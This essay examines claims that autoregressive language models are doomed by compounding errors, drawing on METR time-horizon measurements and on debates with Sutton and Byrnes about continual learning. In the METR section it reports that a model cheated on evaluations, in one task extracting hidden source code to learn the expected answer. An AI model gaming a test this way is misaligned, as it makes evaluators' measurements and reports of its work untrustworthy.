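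P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

Suppose e is 0.1%. An answer of 100 tokens is then correct 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can reduce e, but not that it can remove the problem. If e fell to 0.01%, a model would get 10,000 tokens right 37% of the time, but 100,000 tokens hardly ever. LeCun still called such models "doomed" at a New York seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

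The algebra is correct, and *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts it but questions its assumptions. The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of being wrong, regardless of what happened earlier, and that the model can never undo an error. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

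### When a model can undo its errors

A model that has to answer at once can't take back a wrong digit, but in a chain of thought it can write that the last step was wrong and try another. A commenter in the discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argued that the formula then no longer holds, because the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer. Strictly, a false statement in the working doesn't take the text outside the set of correct answers while the model can still retract it, so e should count only errors the model never repairs. These may be far rarer than its false statements.

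The table assumes that the model makes an error on 0.1% of tokens and repairs a fixed share of them.

| Share of errors repaired | Correct after 10,000 tokens | Correct after 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005% | Practically never |
| 90% | 37% | Practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

Repairing 99% of errors lets the model write a text 100 times as long with the same chance of success. The chance still shrinks exponentially after that, because a few errors are permanent. If no error is permanent, the result is different. Suppose that a model goes off track with a probability of 0.1% per token and, while off track, notices with a probability of 1% per token. In the long run it is on track

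0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) = 91%

of the time, whether the text has 10,000 tokens or a billion.

An outside check helps even more. Suppose the model writes 10,000 tokens in 100 pieces, a program tests each piece, and the model rewrites any piece that fails. Each piece is right 90% of the time, so the model needs about 110 attempts in all. It gets a flawless text every time by writing about 11,000 tokens instead of 10,000, with the same network and error rate that gave one success in 22,000.

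The October mathematics results show how rare permanent errors can be. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of its problems, and Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that the average result took 1 to 20 million tokens. If each attempt was a single chain of a million tokens, and permanent errors caused every failure, such errors occurred about three times per million tokens. At a LeCun-style rate of one per thousand tokens, the chance of even one success would have been less than 1 in 10^400.

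Mathematics is a favorable case because a model can test its steps. Without a test, models are poor at noticing their mistakes. Zhang's models, for example, usually overlooked mistakes in their own accounts of invented physics. Accumulating errors therefore don't limit GPT-style networks in principle, but they do limit present models on tasks where they get no signal that they have made a mistake.

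### How long a task can models finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something close to this, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works, since the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

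| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Too few long tasks for a firm upper limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | Human times mostly estimated |

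The first figure comes from *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, and the second from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. The next two figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the figure, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate, and adds that the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

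The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's older collection took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

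METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR (2026) reports that in one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers for that model as a sound measurement.

These data allow a test of LeCun's formula. If a constant rate of permanent errors caused the failures, then success would fall by the same factor for each extra minute of task length. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. At a constant rate, its success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes would be

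0.8^(289/27) = 9%,

but it was 50%. The model failed more often on short tasks than the formula allows, or less often on long ones.

METR's repeated runs support the same conclusion. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time overall. If random slips had caused the failures and every task had been equally prone to them, it would have passed all six attempts on only about one task in 64. Instead, it passed all six on about a third of the tasks and failed all six on another third. Most of its failures therefore depended on what the task demanded rather than on random slips.

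Some of the mismatch may come from using task length to measure difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Difficulty therefore rises much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also make success fall more gradually with length, even if errors were random within each task. So the data rule out a single error rate as the explanation for how success falls with length, but they don't rule out compounding errors.

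By the formula, a model has to halve its rate of permanent errors to keep the same success rate on a task twice as long. If longer tasks are harder only because of their length, the doubling of task length every 3.6 months means that developers have been halving this error rate just as often. An error rate that keeps halving sets no particular limit on task length, even though LeCun was right that training can't bring it to zero.

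### Why real work goes worse

Models do worse on work that has neither the clear instructions nor the automatic tests of benchmark tasks. For METR's November update, models designed new evaluations for METR's own use, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at the design task, though. A year earlier METR had placed every model "clearly below the bar", and it now places Opus 5.5, the successor to Claude Opus 4.5, "borderline above" it, Faisal reports.

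The gap is also large inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google to find the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time on tasks that take people two to four hours.

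That is a serious objection to reading METR's horizons as the length of an ordinary assignment. It is weaker evidence of a limit below human level, because the comparison doesn't show how often OpenAI's employees would have finished the same tasks, and some research tasks turn out to be impossible even for people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test that did use a human standard. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it sets for employees.

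Accumulating errors don't explain OpenAI's numbers any better than METR's. At a constant error rate, 80% success at 16 minutes would mean about 8% at three hours, far below 46%, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same tasks. Missing background knowledge probably matters more. METR bases its two-hour tasks on what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, without a regular employee's familiarity with the work. An employee gains that familiarity on the job, but a model with fixed weights starts every conversation without it unless someone supplies the background.

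### Fixed weights

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, considers this a fundamental fault. In a September 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said that language models learn from examples of what a person did in a given situation, a kind of data they will never encounter in use. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Language models may be able to answer a question about what will happen next, but "they will not be surprised by what happens next", because nothing in them changes when the answer proves wrong.

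Dwarkesh Patel objected that models do adjust within a chain of thought, for instance by abandoning a failing approach to a problem and starting again. He also asked why developers couldn't begin with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge isn't bad in principle, but said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", because researchers get locked into the human knowledge, and methods that learn from experience then overtake them.

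Go fits Sutton's history, since AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat the version that had used them. Recent AI results in mathematics don't fit it, because the systems that produced them were first trained on human text. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case, closer to planning, in which a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He thinks a model has to learn about the empirical world from the consequences of its actions. This distinction matches results so far, since models lead people by far more in mathematics than in predicting experiments. But nobody has yet given a language model years of experiments to learn from, so we can't conclude from these results that starting from text explains the smaller lead in predicting experiments.

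Sutton doesn't think all neural networks have this fault. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. He now calls networks' tendency to lose old skills when they learn new ones "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) makes a narrower argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He considers a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps. A transformer learns to predict the program's moves throughout this process, and developers then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may imitate a beginner or an expert well, but Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how the program improves. It would have to reproduce the effects of a million changes to the program's weights without changing its own.

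He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, because its training text covers both. But he thinks it can't imitate the month of learning in a way that would extend to years of building a field that no text describes. He thinks notes don't help enough, since no set of notes could make a 15-year-old the equal of a 35-year-old expert. He also predicts that a model with only a giant textbook in its context window would fail to understand and extend a wholly new science.

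Byrnes adds that 10,000 forward passes with a chain of thought would change nothing. He is surely right about that number, but in principle a transformer with unlimited steps and memory can carry out any algorithm, including the one that trains the Atari player. It would write down the player's weights and update them one at a time. If the player has a million weights and learns for a million steps, the transformer would have to write a trillion numbers. At one token per number and 100 tokens per second, this would take more than 300 years, while an ordinary computer running the learning program directly would need hours or days. The limit is therefore practical, but very severe for a model that has only its own text to work with.

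A model with access to a computer could start the learning program itself. Byrnes would reply that the learning then comes from the program and not from imitation. That is fair, but it limits his thesis to imitation. The thesis doesn't cap what a system built around a GPT-style network can do, and he says it doesn't rule out language models scaling to superintelligence.

### Four ways to add knowledge after pretraining

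Models learn most quickly within the context. GPT-5.5 worked out the rules of Zhang's F = mv world this way, from about a dozen descriptions. Byrnes accepts that this kind of learning can replace a small number of weight updates, but doubts that it can replace many more. One reason for doubt is the limited size of the context window. Someone who takes in 200 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, takes in 480 million words in 20 years. That would fill a million-token context window about 600 times, so a model would have to condense the material drastically or learn it some other way.

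A model can get around the limits of its context window by keeping knowledge in files. One commenter under Byrnes's essay asked whether an agent that records a user's favorite color in a database and looks it up later is learning continually. Byrnes answered that this isn't what he means by "real" continual learning, which gives a learner new ways of thinking about the world and not just more information. A reader countered that such a database could conceivably hold the knowledge of 1,000 textbooks that nobody had yet written. Even so, new results in mathematics can build on one another through text, as they do among mathematicians. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for a context window of a million tokens, and OpenAI's answer to Hilbert's question builds on two other results from the same release.

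Models can use a proof in a file more easily than everyday notes because a proof is either valid or not. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a test in which a model's notes contained an irrelevant remark about apples. Claude ignored it, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. The essay predicts that memory will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027 as models get better at judging which notes matter.

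Retraining a model on its own results changes its weights, and this method has the strongest record. After such retraining, Sun and colleagues' model went from solving none of their invented puzzles to solving nearly all of them. This counts as learning even by the standard of Byrnes, who names AlphaZero's self-play as a central example of real learning. Each released model still has fixed weights, but its successor can learn from what it did. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than twice the time horizon, though Cotra's wide error range applies, and other improvements in training may explain much of the gain.

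A developer can't easily retrain a large model every night for every user, because retraining is expensive and tends to damage old skills. A network stores its knowledge across all its weights, so changing them to teach one skill disturbs others. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

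Some newer methods update weights during use. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, trains a second network to read a document and produce a small set of extra weights for the language model in one pass. A commenter under Byrnes's essay describes this as guessing where the first few thousand steps of gradient descent would lead. That is far less learning than in AlphaZero's training or a 20-year career, and Byrnes doesn't count the method as real continual learning. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no frontier model could learn by updating its weights during use when that essay appeared.

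It is also hard to tell whether an updated model has learned something or only memorized it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a benchmark for this, ImprintBench, which tests whether a model drops beliefs that new information has made false, combines new facts with what it knew before, and uses a new fact when a question only hints at it. People with years of experience in a profession do all of this without being prompted, and no method for updating models in use has yet been shown to match even one year of that experience. The obstacles researchers have identified are expense, forgetting and the lack of reliable feedback outside mathematics and programming, none of which follows from predicting the next token.
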